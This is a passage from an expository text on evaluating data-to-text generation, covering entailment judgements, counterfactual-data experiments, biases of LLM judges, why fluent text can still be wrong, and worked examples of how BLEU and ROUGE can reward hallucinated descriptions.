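Whether a recorded temperature of "above 22°C" supports the text "a warm day" depends on how K defines "warm". The text follows if "warm" means above 20°C, but not if it means above 25°C, because the temperature could be 23°C. Neither cut-off is correct in general, since 23°C is warm for Prague in March and cool for Dubai in July. An evaluator can make annotators more consistent by choosing a cut-off in advance, but the cut-off is still arbitrary.

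Dušek and Kasner's automatic check uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. It marked "cheap" as an error where the data gave the price as under £20, and they list this case as a problem in how the model interprets values. Most diners would probably accept the paraphrase, but it loses information, because a reader who sees "cheap" can't tell that the limit is £20.

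The NLI model also rejected "adults only" as a wording of "family-friendly: no", and Dušek and Kasner again list this as a problem of interpretation. This rejection is easier to defend because the wording goes beyond the data. A restaurant can be unsuitable for families and still admit children, but "adults only" suggests that it doesn't.

Inferring a person's nationality from their birthplace gives a probable answer, but entailment requires certainty. Most people born in Prague are Czech, but Madeleine Albright was born there and became the American secretary of state. If the inference were right for, say, 95% of people, applying it to all 728,321 biographies in WikiBio would give more than 36,000 people the wrong nationality, mainly people who had moved between countries.

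Researchers have not treated such inferences consistently. *Sticking to the Facts* (2019) gives a WikiBio example in which the table has no nationality, and treats the nationality in the generated text as made up. *Data-to-text Generation by Splicing Together Nearest Neighbors* (2021) uses the category "implicit contradiction" for texts that conflict with something the table only suggests, such as a nationality suggested by a person's name. It found three such errors in 50 texts from one of its systems. It is hard to see why a name could be enough to show that a stated nationality is wrong but could never support one.

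Job titles raise the same difficulty. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, a triple gave neurology as Ľubomír Lisý's field, and a model wrote that he is a neurologist. Many human readers would accept this, but a language model acting as judge marked it as a wrong relation because working in a field doesn't necessarily mean practising the profession.

### Data that conflict with a model's training

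A model that replaces the data with facts from its training can introduce errors, even if the replacement may seem useful when the data are wrong, because data are often newer than the model. For example, if a club has just appointed a new coach, the model might replace the correct name in the record with the previous coach's name.

Researchers test for this by deliberately changing the data. Axelsson and Skantze's three conditions are now a common design: factual triples, counterfactual triples made by swapping in other real names and values, and fictional triples about invented things. In their own results, out of 490 facts per condition, GPT-3.5 omitted 2 factual, 8 counterfactual and 13 fictional ones, and misstated 17, 12 and 9 respectively. The model was therefore more likely to include familiar facts, but also more likely to misstate them.

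The 2024 GEM shared task, a competition for data-to-text systems, used the same design with sets of two to seven triples. A factual triple might give Barack Obama's birth year as 1961, its counterfactual version would give that year for Lady Gaga, and a fictional one has "Wonyer Lator" born in 4397. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, compared ratings from crowd workers with the average ratings of four LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score texts. The scores below, from 1 to 7, are for English texts and measure whether a text contains only information from the data:

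| System | Humans: factual | Humans: counterfactual | Humans: fictional | LLM judges: factual | LLM judges: counterfactual | LLM judges: fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST (prompted model with retrieved examples) | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 | 6.86 | 6.66 | 6.89 |
| DipInfo-UniTo (rules and language models) | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 | 6.88 | 6.80 | 6.82 |
| OSU CompLing (fine-tuned model) | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 | 6.69 | 6.58 | 6.53 |
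| RDFpyrealb (rules only) | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 | 6.73 | 6.68 | 6.79 |

On counterfactual data, the human scores fell by 0.28 to 0.55 points for the three systems that use language models, but by only 0.08 for the rule-based system, whose rules treat every value alike. If the raters had simply disliked strange statements, the rule-based system's score should have fallen more, so at least part of the decline seems to come from the systems. The LLM judges' scores fell much less, perhaps because the judges gave so many texts the maximum score that there was little room for differences.

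The size of the effect also depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models passages that agreed or conflicted with answers the models had given without them. Conflict made little difference when a model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. But every model did worse with conflicting passages when it had to find an answer by paraphrase or inference, using the passage alone. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, about 31 percentage points between passages that agreed with its earlier answers and implausible ones that contradicted them. Putting a few triples into words is closer to copying, which suggests the effect should be modest there.

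Question-answering researchers now build such conflicts on a large scale. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) contains 99,094 training examples in which a program replaced a name in the passage with another of the same type. *FIDES* (2026), which tests a method for making models follow retrieved passages, also includes 8,000 unaltered questions to check that the method does no harm when there is no conflict.

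### The Czech and Slovak experiment

Kochelka and colleagues carried out the most detailed recent test for data-to-text generation. They took questions and answers that native speakers had written about Czech and Slovak topics and had a language model convert them into triples. They made the counterfactual versions by swapping in other entities of the same type, and the fictional versions by using invented entities. This produced 2,847 inputs.

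Each of the nine models described every input in all four languages, from English to Upper Sorbian, which gave 11,388 outputs per model. An LLM judge, Kimi K3, scored each output for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Its instructions said never to penalise a statement for being implausible. The judge also labelled the errors. Before generating texts, each model had classified the inputs as factual, fictional or counterfactual, and the table groups the error rates by that classification:

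| Model size | Model's own classification | Wrong language or format | Hallucination | Reversed relation | Wrong relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | factual | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Large | fictional | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Large | counterfactual | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Medium | factual | 4.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Medium | fictional | 1.7% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
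| Medium | counterfactual | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Small | factual | 20.6% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Small | fictional | 23.7% | 12.8% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Small | counterfactual | 34.6% | 7.2% | 2.9% | 6.1% |

A reversed relation keeps the right names but swaps their roles. In one example, Ferdinand d'Este voiced a character in the data, but the model wrote that the character voiced Ferdinand d'Este. Small models left out facts far more often than large ones. They named a wrong entity in 2.1% to 4.7% of outputs, compared with 0.6% to 0.7% for the large models. The medium and small models hallucinated about two to three and a half times as often on inputs they had classified as fictional or counterfactual as on other inputs. The large models showed almost no difference.

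For the main comparison, Kochelka and colleagues used only the 912 items that existed in all three versions. Averaged over all models and languages, faithfulness was 4.49 for factual inputs, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. The counterfactual penalty was 0.049 points before rounding, equivalent to about one output in 20 losing a point. When a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, scored the same outputs, the penalty was 0.177, equivalent to more than one in six losing a point.

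Kochelka and colleagues trust Kimi more because its scores agreed better with human scores. They scored 540 outputs by hand and used them to refine the judges' instructions, then scored another 108 that they had not used for refinement. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and which counts large disagreements more heavily. Kimi reached 0.712 on the first sample and 0.711 on the second. DeepSeek fell from 0.555 to 0.350, a sign that the instructions had been fitted too closely to the first sample. Claude Opus 5's scores agreed best with the human scores, but it was too expensive to run on the full set.

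They also told each judge which inputs were factual, fictional or counterfactual. DeepSeek's average score then rose by 0.148 and its agreement with people dropped. Kimi's rose by 0.050, which was within the variation between two runs of the same judge.

However, Kimi has its own bias. Its scores exceeded the human scores by 0.35 points on factual inputs but by only 0.16 on counterfactual ones. This 0.19-point difference is almost four times the penalty of 0.049. Simply subtracting one from the other would be wrong, because the hand-scored sample deliberately included many difficult outputs. But the penalty could still come from the judge rather than from the models that wrote the texts.

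Kochelka and colleagues conclude that a judge can agree well with people overall and still have a bias that correlates with the variable an experiment compares. On the first sample, DeepSeek was within one point of the human score 80.9% of the time, which did not reveal the problem. If DeepSeek had been the only judge, the study would have reported a clear conflict between data and memory. The judges' error labels also differed. For large models, on inputs they had classified as counterfactual, Kimi found hallucinations in 0.7% of outputs and DeepSeek in 10.7%. Kochelka and colleagues recommend checking judges against human scores not used for tuning, and comparing more than one judge.

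The bias doesn't always run in the same direction. In the GEM results, the LLM judges' scores fell less on counterfactual data than people's scores did, while Kimi's bias would tend to exaggerate a drop. GEM also got its human scores from crowd workers, whereas Kochelka and colleagues did their own scoring with shared guidelines.

Another reason to be careful with the average is that many of the counterfactual triples may have contradicted nothing in the models' training. Kochelka and colleagues chose local facts because models were less likely to have memorised them, but a triple can't contradict a fact the model never learned. The models' low accuracy also suggests that they hadn't learned many of these facts. The best model classified only 54.2% of inputs correctly, where guessing would give about 33%, and the three smallest were close to guessing.

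Grouping the results by each model's own classification should help with this, but it showed no consistent pattern. As a group, the small models scored lowest on inputs they had classified as counterfactual, yet two of the three scored higher on those inputs than on the ones they had classified as factual. The group average shows the reverse partly because the most faithful small model classified 94% of its inputs as factual, which raised the average for that category.

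Individual outputs still show the conflict. Llama 4 Scout changed the date of the Battle of White Mountain back to 1620, and it rejected 1848 as the release year of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. Such errors could be frequent on well-known facts and still produce only a tiny average penalty, if those facts make up a small part of the data. Telling the models to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false, lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.012 points.

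In the study, a judge that didn't see the triples scored fluency separately. Large models still scored 4.85 for faithfulness in Upper Sorbian, but their fluency fell to 3.53. The gap was 1.32 points, compared with 0.54 in English. The small models averaged only 1.43 for faithfulness in Upper Sorbian, largely because, under the instructions, any text in the wrong language or still in the form of triples received the lowest score.

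The fluency figures are less certain than the faithfulness figures. Kimi's agreement with people on fluency was only 0.553, and its scores averaged half a point lower than theirs, with the gap varying by language. None of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian, although their knowledge of Czech and Slovak let them check the facts. Small differences in fluency between languages therefore mean little, but the drop in Upper Sorbian is large. More faithful models weren't always more fluent. gpt-oss-120b had the highest faithfulness score, 4.96, but scored 3.98 for fluency, while the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B scored 4.84 for faithfulness and 4.13 for fluency.

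## Why a fluent text can still be wrong

Fluency is how natural and grammatical a text reads, judged without the source data. "Blue Spice is a cheap French restaurant in the riverside area" is as fluent as the same sentence with "Italian" in place of "French", and a reader who hasn't seen the source data can't tell which is right. Older neural systems often produced broken sentences that alerted readers to errors, such as one in which the Rockets out-rebounded the Rockets, but current language models rarely do.

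### Measuring fluency

Most evaluators measure fluency by asking people to rate it. Sedoc and colleagues had crowd workers rate from 1 to 7 whether a text "flows well and is easy to read", and separately score its grammar and spelling. They treat both as qualities of the text regardless of the input, and contrast them with two accuracy scores, one for omissions and one for additions. Axelsson and Skantze used two sliders, one for grammar (extremely poor to perfect) and one for coherence (incoherent to highly coherent).

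The automatic alternative is to ask how probable a language model finds the text. For a text of T words, the score is the average log-probability of each word given the words before it:

fluency score = (1/T) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})]

Ordinary English scores higher than scrambled words. Researchers often report this score as perplexity, the exponential of the negative score, so lower is better.

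Neither this formula nor the instructions for rating fluency refer to the source data. Suppose two restaurants are called Blue Spice, one Italian and one French, and are otherwise alike. The sentence with "French" is right about one and wrong about the other, but any measure that takes only the text as its input gives it the same score both times. Even a better measure of fluency therefore can't detect hallucinations. It can't detect omissions either, because a text that leaves out the price can still read smoothly.

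A wrong text can even get a higher probability score than a correct one. "In the city centre" is a much more common phrase than "in the riverside area", so a description that wrongly puts Blue Spice in the city centre will probably score higher than one that correctly puts it in the riverside area.

Human ratings don't separate fluency from accuracy as cleanly as the definition suggests. In the shared task, the same people scored both for each pair of table and text, so one judgement could affect the other. Hiding the data from whoever scores fluency avoids this, as Kochelka and colleagues did with their LLM judge. Fluency can also drop while a text stays faithful to the data, as happened when their large models wrote in Upper Sorbian.

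### How a familiar phrase can displace a fact

A data-to-text model does have access to the data while it writes. It chooses each word using this probability, where D is the data and s is the text so far:

P(next word | D, s)

Both D and s affect the result, and they can favour different words. Bayes' rule, a basic law of probability, separates their effects. For two candidate words a and b:

P(a | D, s) / P(b | D, s) = [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] × [P(D | s, a) / P(D | s, b)]

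The first ratio on the right is how much more common a is than b after these words, regardless of the data. The second is how much better the data fit a than b. A neural model doesn't compute the two ratios separately, but the equation shows that if the wrong word is ten times as common as the right one, the data must favour the right one by more than ten to one to make it more probable.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The record places Blue Spice in the riverside area, and the model has written "Blue Spice is a cheap Italian restaurant in the". Judging by those words alone, "city" (as in "city centre") has a probability of 0.60 and "riverside" only 0.05. The last two columns show the result if the record multiplies the weight of "riverside" by 5 or by 100, relative to every other word:

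| Next word | Preceding words alone | Record has a weak effect (×5) | Record has a strong effect (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| city | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| riverside | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| all other words | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

With the weak effect, a system that always takes the most probable word writes "city". The model did use the record, which made "riverside" four times as probable as before, but this was not enough to outweigh its habit of writing "city". "Centre" is then very likely to come next, which produces a fluent sentence that contradicts the data. With the strong effect, "riverside" is the most probable word, but a system that draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities would still write "city" one time in ten.

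An early mistake also becomes part of s. Once "city centre" is in the text, a remark about nearby shops and theatres becomes more probable, even though the record doesn't support it either.

The unfounded "survived by" in GPT-3.5's biographies from Axelsson and Skantze's study seems to be a real example of this. They note that an earlier study found almost no additions from T5 and BART, two older models fine-tuned on similar data. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning on references that keep to the triples weakens a model's general writing patterns, while references that go beyond the data would strengthen them.

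### Uncertainty as a warning sign

If a wrong word is only slightly more probable than the alternatives, the model's probabilities might indicate the risk of hallucination. Xiao and Wang tested this idea on the neural models of the time in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021). They define the chance of hallucinating at each step as the total probability of all words the input does not support. In the invented example, if "city" is the only unsupported word, that chance is 0.50 in the weak case and 0.10 in the strong one.

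Nobody can list the unsupported words automatically, so Xiao and Wang used the model's overall uncertainty instead. They measured it as entropy, which is zero when one word has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

Entropy is an imperfect measure of the risk of error. A model that gives "cheap" and "inexpensive" a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.69, the same as a model evenly split between "riverside" and "city", but only the second is at risk of an error. If the correct word is "riverside" and a model gives it a probability of 0.02 and "city" 0.98, the entropy is only 0.10, yet the model will almost certainly be wrong.

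In practice uncertainty was still informative. Xiao and Wang trained a model on ToTTo, ranked its sentences by average uncertainty, and had people judge sentences from the top, middle and bottom 5%:

| Uncertainty | Fluent | Faithful | Covers less than the reference text |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 46.0% | 41.3% | 79.4% |
| Medium | 87.3% | 78.9% | 35.2% |
| Low | 100.0% | 99.0% | 22.2% |

Fluency and faithfulness rise together here, probably in part because some tables are easier to describe. But 87.3% of the sentences in the medium group were fluent and only 78.9% were faithful, so at least 8.4% were fluent but unfaithful. Image captions showed a similar pattern. The four models tested described the wrong action in 0% to 3% of cases at the lowest level of uncertainty and in 22% to 44% at the highest.

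Xiao and Wang then tried to reduce hallucination by penalising uncertainty during generation. Their system kept several promising partial sentences at each step, a standard method called beam search, and scored them like this:

score = log P(text | data) − λ × uncertainty

The uncertainty in this formula is the disagreement among five separately trained models, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. People judged 100 outputs per setting. With no penalty, they rated 92% fluent and 79% faithful. The most faithful setting, with λ at 10, was less fluent, at 83% fluent and 84% faithful. With λ at 20, the figures were 73% and 80%. The five-point gain in faithfulness could easily be chance, but the fall in fluency from 92% to 73% is much harder to explain that way.

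In a sentence about the actress Janet Gaynor and her Academy Award, the system without the penalty gave the reason for the award as "for his performance in janet gaynor". With the penalty, the sentence ended after the name of the award, which removed the false part. But the penalty also removed true statements that the models were unsure of. For example, a sentence about a sailor's 164 points at the 2008 Olympics no longer mentioned the Olympics. Some of the reduction in hallucination therefore came with omissions. Xiao and Wang also acknowledge that a very confident model can still hallucinate.

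### Fluent texts from fresh data

By 2024, models could write from data with no task-specific training, but they might have been trained on the older benchmarks' published test sets, including the reference texts. To avoid this problem, Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, built Quintd, a tool that downloads new data from public web services. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they collected 100 test inputs in each of five domains: five-day weather data, phone specifications, ice hockey results, health statistics over time, and facts about entities from Wikidata. The inputs had no reference texts, so evaluators had to compare each output with its data.

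They tested three open 7-billion-parameter models (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and added GPT-3.5 for comparison. Every model received the same instructions to write one brief, fluent paragraph using only facts derivable from the data.

In preliminary trials, the models guessed a unit when a number had none, which is risky for wind speed. The inputs were too long to include a full worked example, so Kasner and Dušek showed the models a sample text without its data. The models then put names from the sample into their outputs, another case where preceding words overrode the data.

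One hundred crowd workers each marked the errors in 20 outputs, and GPT-4 separately marked the same 2,000 outputs, using the same four categories. "Incorrect" and "not checkable" correspond closely to intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. "Misleading" covers statements that give a false impression in context, and "other" covers problems like bad grammar, poor style, irrelevance and repetition.

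The crowd workers found at least one error in 85.6% of outputs from Llama 2, 81.2% from Mistral and 75.6% from Zephyr, an average of just over 80%. GPT-4 found errors in 89.4% to 94.0% of the same models' outputs. Both found fewer outputs with errors from GPT-3.5, 60.6% for the crowd workers and 75.8% for GPT-4. The crowd workers and GPT-4 often marked different words, so the overall rates are more trustworthy than any single mark.

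The kind of error depended heavily on the domain. These are the crowd workers' counts per output, averaged over the three open models:

| Domain | Incorrect | Not checkable | Misleading | Other | Outputs with any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4.71 | 1.90 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 91% |
| Health statistics | 1.80 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 86% |
| Ice hockey | 1.28 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 84% |
| Wikidata entities | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 73% |
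| Phones | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 69% |

Most errors are contradictions when the model has to work something out from the data, such as the lowest temperature on Thursday or the winner of a match, and additions when the facts can go straight into a sentence. For example, Mistral and GPT-3.5 covered the short Wikidata record for a company called Driven Brands in one sentence, but Llama 2 added a founding year and a headquarters, which GPT-4 marked as not checkable. Phone descriptions also included advertising language, such as GPT-3.5's "sleek and compact design".

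The hockey texts contain the clearest examples of fluent errors. Kristall Saratov lost 1-5 at home to HC Norilsk. Llama 2 wrote that Saratov "won the game with a final score of 1-5" and had led throughout. Mistral wrote that Saratov won 1-0, then ended the same paragraph by saying that Norilsk won 3-1.

Kasner and Dušek did not collect fluency ratings. They based their statement that the texts were fluent on preliminary trials, where they found the vast majority grammatically and stylistically correct. The crowd workers' annotations give this some support, since they marked only 7.6% to 13.6% of the open models' outputs with the "other" category, and not all of those cases concerned language.

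### Newer models on the same inputs

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, returned to the same test inputs with models from 2025. Another language model, GPT-5.1, marked the errors, using the same four categories. The next table sets their counts of errors per output beside the crowd workers' counts from 2024. All the models in it worked from a prompt alone, and the number after "Qwen3" is the model's size in billions of parameters:

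| Domain | Three 7B models (2024 study) | GPT-3.5 (2024 study) | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 7.66 | 2.57 | 6.10 | 2.53 | 0.76 |
| Health statistics | 2.65 | 1.07 | 2.11 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Ice hockey | 2.34 | 1.43 | 1.38 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Wikidata entities | 1.50 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Phones | 1.86 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 0.49 | 1.05 |

The average error count over the five domains falls from 3.20 for the 7B models to 0.57 for GPT-4.1. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the annotators changed. GPT-5.1 was told not to be too strict and to accept rounded values, which would lower its counts. But GPT-4 found more errors overall in the 2024 outputs than people did, so comparing GPT-4's counts with GPT-5.1's would make the improvement look larger.

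The inputs were also no longer new, since Kasner and Dušek had published them along with the models' outputs. For *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) downloaded new data on weather, phones and football, and generated texts with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and two smaller models. But they used those texts to compare annotators, not to rank the models that generated them.

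The 80% figure describes small models from 2023 and shouldn't be quoted as a fact about language models in general. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 are no longer recent either, so the best current models may well make fewer errors than the models in the table.

### How much depends on the task

In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, large models hallucinated in fewer than 1% of outputs, compared with the 80% that contained errors in 2024. The two figures come from different models, tasks and definitions of an error. Comparing one model across several tasks helps isolate the effect of the task.

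Kasner and Dušek used the same GPT-3.5 prompt and the same pool of human annotators in all five of their domains. The annotators found a contradiction of the data in 4% of the Wikidata descriptions, but in 64% of the weather forecasts and 64% of the hockey reports. Input length can't fully explain the difference. Hockey records average 335 tokens (words or pieces of words) and phone records average 1,280, according to Song and colleagues, yet GPT-3.5 contradicted only 15% of the phone records. A writer can copy a phone's specifications one by one, but has to match each period's scores to the right team in a hockey report.

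Error counts also depend on the length of the output. GPT-3.5 made about five times as many errors per weather forecast as per Wikidata description (2.57 against 0.52), but the forecasts were about three times as long. Per 100 tokens, the error rates were much closer, at 2.3 and 1.5.

The share of texts with at least one error exaggerates this effect of length. If every statement had a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a text with three statements would contain an error 9% of the time and a text with 20 statements 46% of the time, although the system is equally reliable in both. A fair comparison of error rates for triples and for long files therefore needs the rate per statement as well.

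Fine-tuning can also help a model on one kind of data and hurt it on another. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on WebNLG, whose inputs have at most seven triples, and then tested them on the five new domains. The 32B model improved in four of them. The 1.7B model improved on Wikidata entities, which resemble WebNLG, but its errors per weather forecast rose from 6.10 to 16.66.

The same small model did much better when Song and colleagues instead trained it on texts written by a large model. The large model wrote these texts for other inputs from the five domains, including shortened and altered ones. The small model's best versions made 0.03 errors per hockey report and 2.01 per weather forecast. Two LLM judges found that it also covered more of the data than other models of its size, so it did not reduce errors by writing less.

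This training affected the two kinds of hallucination differently. Averaged across the domains, the best small model made 0.05 uncheckable statements per output, compared with 0.53 for the prompted version. The trained model still contradicted the data 1.13 times per output, more than any of the large models. This pattern makes sense if uncheckable statements come mostly from a writing style that new examples can replace, while contradictions come from misreading complicated data.

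In these results, the number of errors depended about as much on the task as on the model. GPT-4.1 made nine times as many errors in phone descriptions as in Wikidata descriptions. On the Wikidata inputs, the 7B models made about 12 times as many errors as GPT-4.1.

### Whether fluency can stand in for accuracy

Someone could object that better models are usually both more fluent and more accurate, so fluency should be a reasonable guide after all. The shared task offers good evidence for this. These are the average human scores for English from Sedoc and colleagues, on a scale from 1 to 7:

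| System | Fluency | No omissions | No additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.98 | 5.89 | 5.66 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.78 | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN (fine-tuned model) | 5.75 | 5.43 | 5.31 |
| OSU CompLing | 5.23 | 4.73 | 4.56 |
| DCU-NLG-Small (rules, then a paraphrasing model) | 5.07 | 4.47 | 4.31 |
| RDFpyrealb (rules only) | 4.60 | 5.57 | 5.24 |

The five systems that use a neural language model rank in the same order in every column. Only RDFpyrealb, which is built entirely from rules, departs from this order, with the worst fluency and middling to good accuracy. DCU-NLG-Small also starts from handwritten rules but uses a small neural model to reword the result. It scored about half a point higher than RDFpyrealb for fluency and about a point lower on both accuracy scores. The two systems differ in other ways, but Sedoc and colleagues attribute the higher fluency and lower accuracy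 to the rewording.

The fluency and accuracy columns may agree partly because awkward prose lowered people's accuracy scores. Sedoc and colleagues suspect this because LLM judges tended to rank the rule-based system higher for accuracy than people did. The LLM judges' scores for fluency and accuracy were also only weakly related. In Spanish, people's ratings of the two qualities for individual texts had a correlation of around 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weaker support for the objection than it looks, because only three systems took part in Spanish and one was clearly the worst at everything. Pooling its texts with the others would produce a correlation even if fluency were no guide to accuracy within any one system.

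Fluency scores might therefore help someone choose between systems. They are less useful for finding the wrong texts or sentences in one system's output, because fluency barely varies there. The LLM judges in the shared task gave the four most fluent systems average scores between 6.82 and 6.95 out of 7, which leaves almost no room to separate good texts from bad ones.

In Kasner and Dušek's study, a reader who distrusted only the badly written texts would have accepted more than four-fifths of the faulty ones from every model. Crowd workers found some kind of error in 85.6% of Llama 2's outputs and an "other" error, a category that includes faults of grammar and style, in 7.6%. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 78.0% of outputs that contained a false, unsupported or misleading statement but had no marked fault of grammar or style. The same subtraction gives 67.6% for Mistral,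 64.0% for Zephyr and 54.4% for GPT-3.5.

Fluency also doesn't show which sentence within a text is wrong. Llama 2's hockey report correctly describes Kristall Saratov as hosting HC Norilsk, then wrongly describes Saratov as the winner in the next sentence. Both sentences are fluent, and a reader can find the error only by checking the score in the data.

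## How BLEU is computed and why it can reward a wrong text

Checking every text against its data by hand is slow, so researchers often use automatic scores. Most of these compare the text with a reference text instead of with the data. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025), a review of 113 studies that generated medical text, counts 74 that used the ROUGE score and 60 that used BLEU. The neural RotoWire model got a higher BLEU score than the more accurate template system, which is possible because of how BLEU is computed.

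### The formula

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy") in 2002 for machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it calculates a precision, the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

pₙ = matching n-grams in the text / all n-grams in the text

BLEU "clips" the matches, so each occurrence of an n-gram in the reference can match only once. Without clipping, the text "restaurant restaurant restaurant" would have a p₁ of 1 against any reference that contains the word. If the reference contains it once, clipping reduces p₁ to 1/3.

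The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the length of the text and r the length of the reference. The penalty is necessary because a fragment can have perfect precision. Every n-gram in "Blue Spice is a" appears in a reference that begins with those words, but if the reference has 12 words, the penalty lowers the score from 1 to 0.14.

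BLEU scores run from 0 to 1, though researchers often multiply them by 100, as in the RotoWire figures of 14.49 and 6.78. BLEU is meant for a whole test set and adds up the matches and the totals over all the texts before dividing, so the single-sentence scores below only illustrate the arithmetic.

### Four descriptions of Blue Spice

The reference is "Blue Spice is a cheap Italian restaurant in the riverside area." It has 12 tokens, counting the full stop as one. Suppose four systems describe the same record:

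- **Swap:** "Blue Spice is a cheap French restaurant in the riverside area."
- **Addition:** "Blue Spice is a cheap vegetarian Italian restaurant in the riverside area."
- **Omission:** "Blue Spice is a cheap Italian restaurant."
- **Paraphrase:** "Blue Spice serves inexpensive Italian food by the river."

In the swap, "French" is the only token that isn't in the reference, so p₁ is 11/12. The word belongs to two of the 11 2-grams, three of the 10 3-grams and four of the nine 4-grams, and all the others match. The product of the four precisions is 0.292, and its fourth root is 0.73. The same calculation for the other texts gives:

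| Text | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Addition | 12/13 | 10/12 | 8/11 | 6/10 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Omission | 8/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Paraphrase | 5/10 | 1/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0.82 | 0 |

The two texts with hallucinations score highest. The paraphrase scores zero, although it is the only text that expresses the whole record correctly (if "by the river" is a fair wording of "in the riverside area"). It shares no 3-gram with the reference, so its 3-gram precision is zero, which makes the whole product zero.

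ROUGE, which is more common for summaries, measures recall, the share of the reference that also appears in the text. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference. The addition scores 1.00, because the text still contains every word of the reference in order after "vegetarian" is inserted. The swap scores 0.92, the omission 0.67 and the paraphrase 0.42. Many researchers report a version that also includes precision, but the addition still scores 0.96.

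Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) give a similar example in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*. They wrote several versions of a WikiBio sentence about the drummer Michael Dahlquist. The version that puts him in the wrong band scores 0.79 on BLEU, higher than the 0.73 for a correct version that adds his birthplace from the table.

### Why the wrong texts score higher

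The argument that BLEU can rank a wrong text above a correct one has four premises:

1. BLEU does not use the data.
2. It gives every word the same weight.
3. A wrong name affects few n-grams.
4. A correct rewording can affect many.

BLEU's formula compares the generated text only with the reference, never with the data. This comparison can indirectly check the text against the data, but only if the reference contains the right facts. One E2E reference mentions "Tuscan Beef" at £10.50, which is not in the data, so a system that invented the same detail would gain points. On RotoWire, each writer chose a few statistics out of hundreds, so a system that reports other true statistics loses points.

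Small changes to the reference sentence show the effect of equal weighting. Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" gives a BLEU score of 0.73, the same as replacing "Italian" with "French". Inserting "not" before "a cheap Italian restaurant" gives 0.76, although it reverses the meaning. Calling the restaurant "Red Spice" would send a diner to the wrong restaurant, yet it lowers the score least, to 0.90, because the first word of a text belongs to only one n-gram of each length.

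Some related metrics, such as CIDEr, give more weight to n-grams that occur in few references. A wrong cuisine then lowers the score more than a wrong "the", but so does an unusual synonym, so the weighting doesn't distinguish errors from rewordings.

The third premise becomes stronger as texts get longer. If a text of L tokens matches its reference except for one word, and that word isn't near either end, the precisions are:

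pₙ = 1 − n / (L − n + 1)

The BLEU score is 0.73 with 12 tokens and 0.97 with 100 tokens. In a game summary of 337 words, the average length in RotoWire, naming the wrong winner once would lower the BLEU score by less than 0.01.

However, this calculation assumes that the rest of the text matches the reference. In that case, BLEU gives the correct text a higher score than the same text with one wrong fact, as the original sentence with "Italian" scores 1. But "Blue Spice serves inexpensive French food by the river" scores zero, just like its correct version. BLEU does not generally score wrong texts higher, but a factual error affects the score less than how closely the wording follows the reference.

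Word-overlap metrics can also give a low score to a real system output that people rate highly. Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, give the example "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", for which the reference was "the donatello has internet". People gave the output a median rating of 6 out of 6, but its word-overlap scores averaged 1.4 when converted to the same scale.

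### Whether the problem can be fixed

One remedy is to use several references, so that a text can match any of them. Suppose a second writer described the restaurant as "Blue Spice serves cheap Italian food by the river." The paraphrase now differs from a reference by a single word, and its score rises from 0 to 0.66, but the text with "French" still scores 0.73. For the paraphrase to score higher, the references would have to include almost its exact wording, and nobody can collect every good wording in advance.

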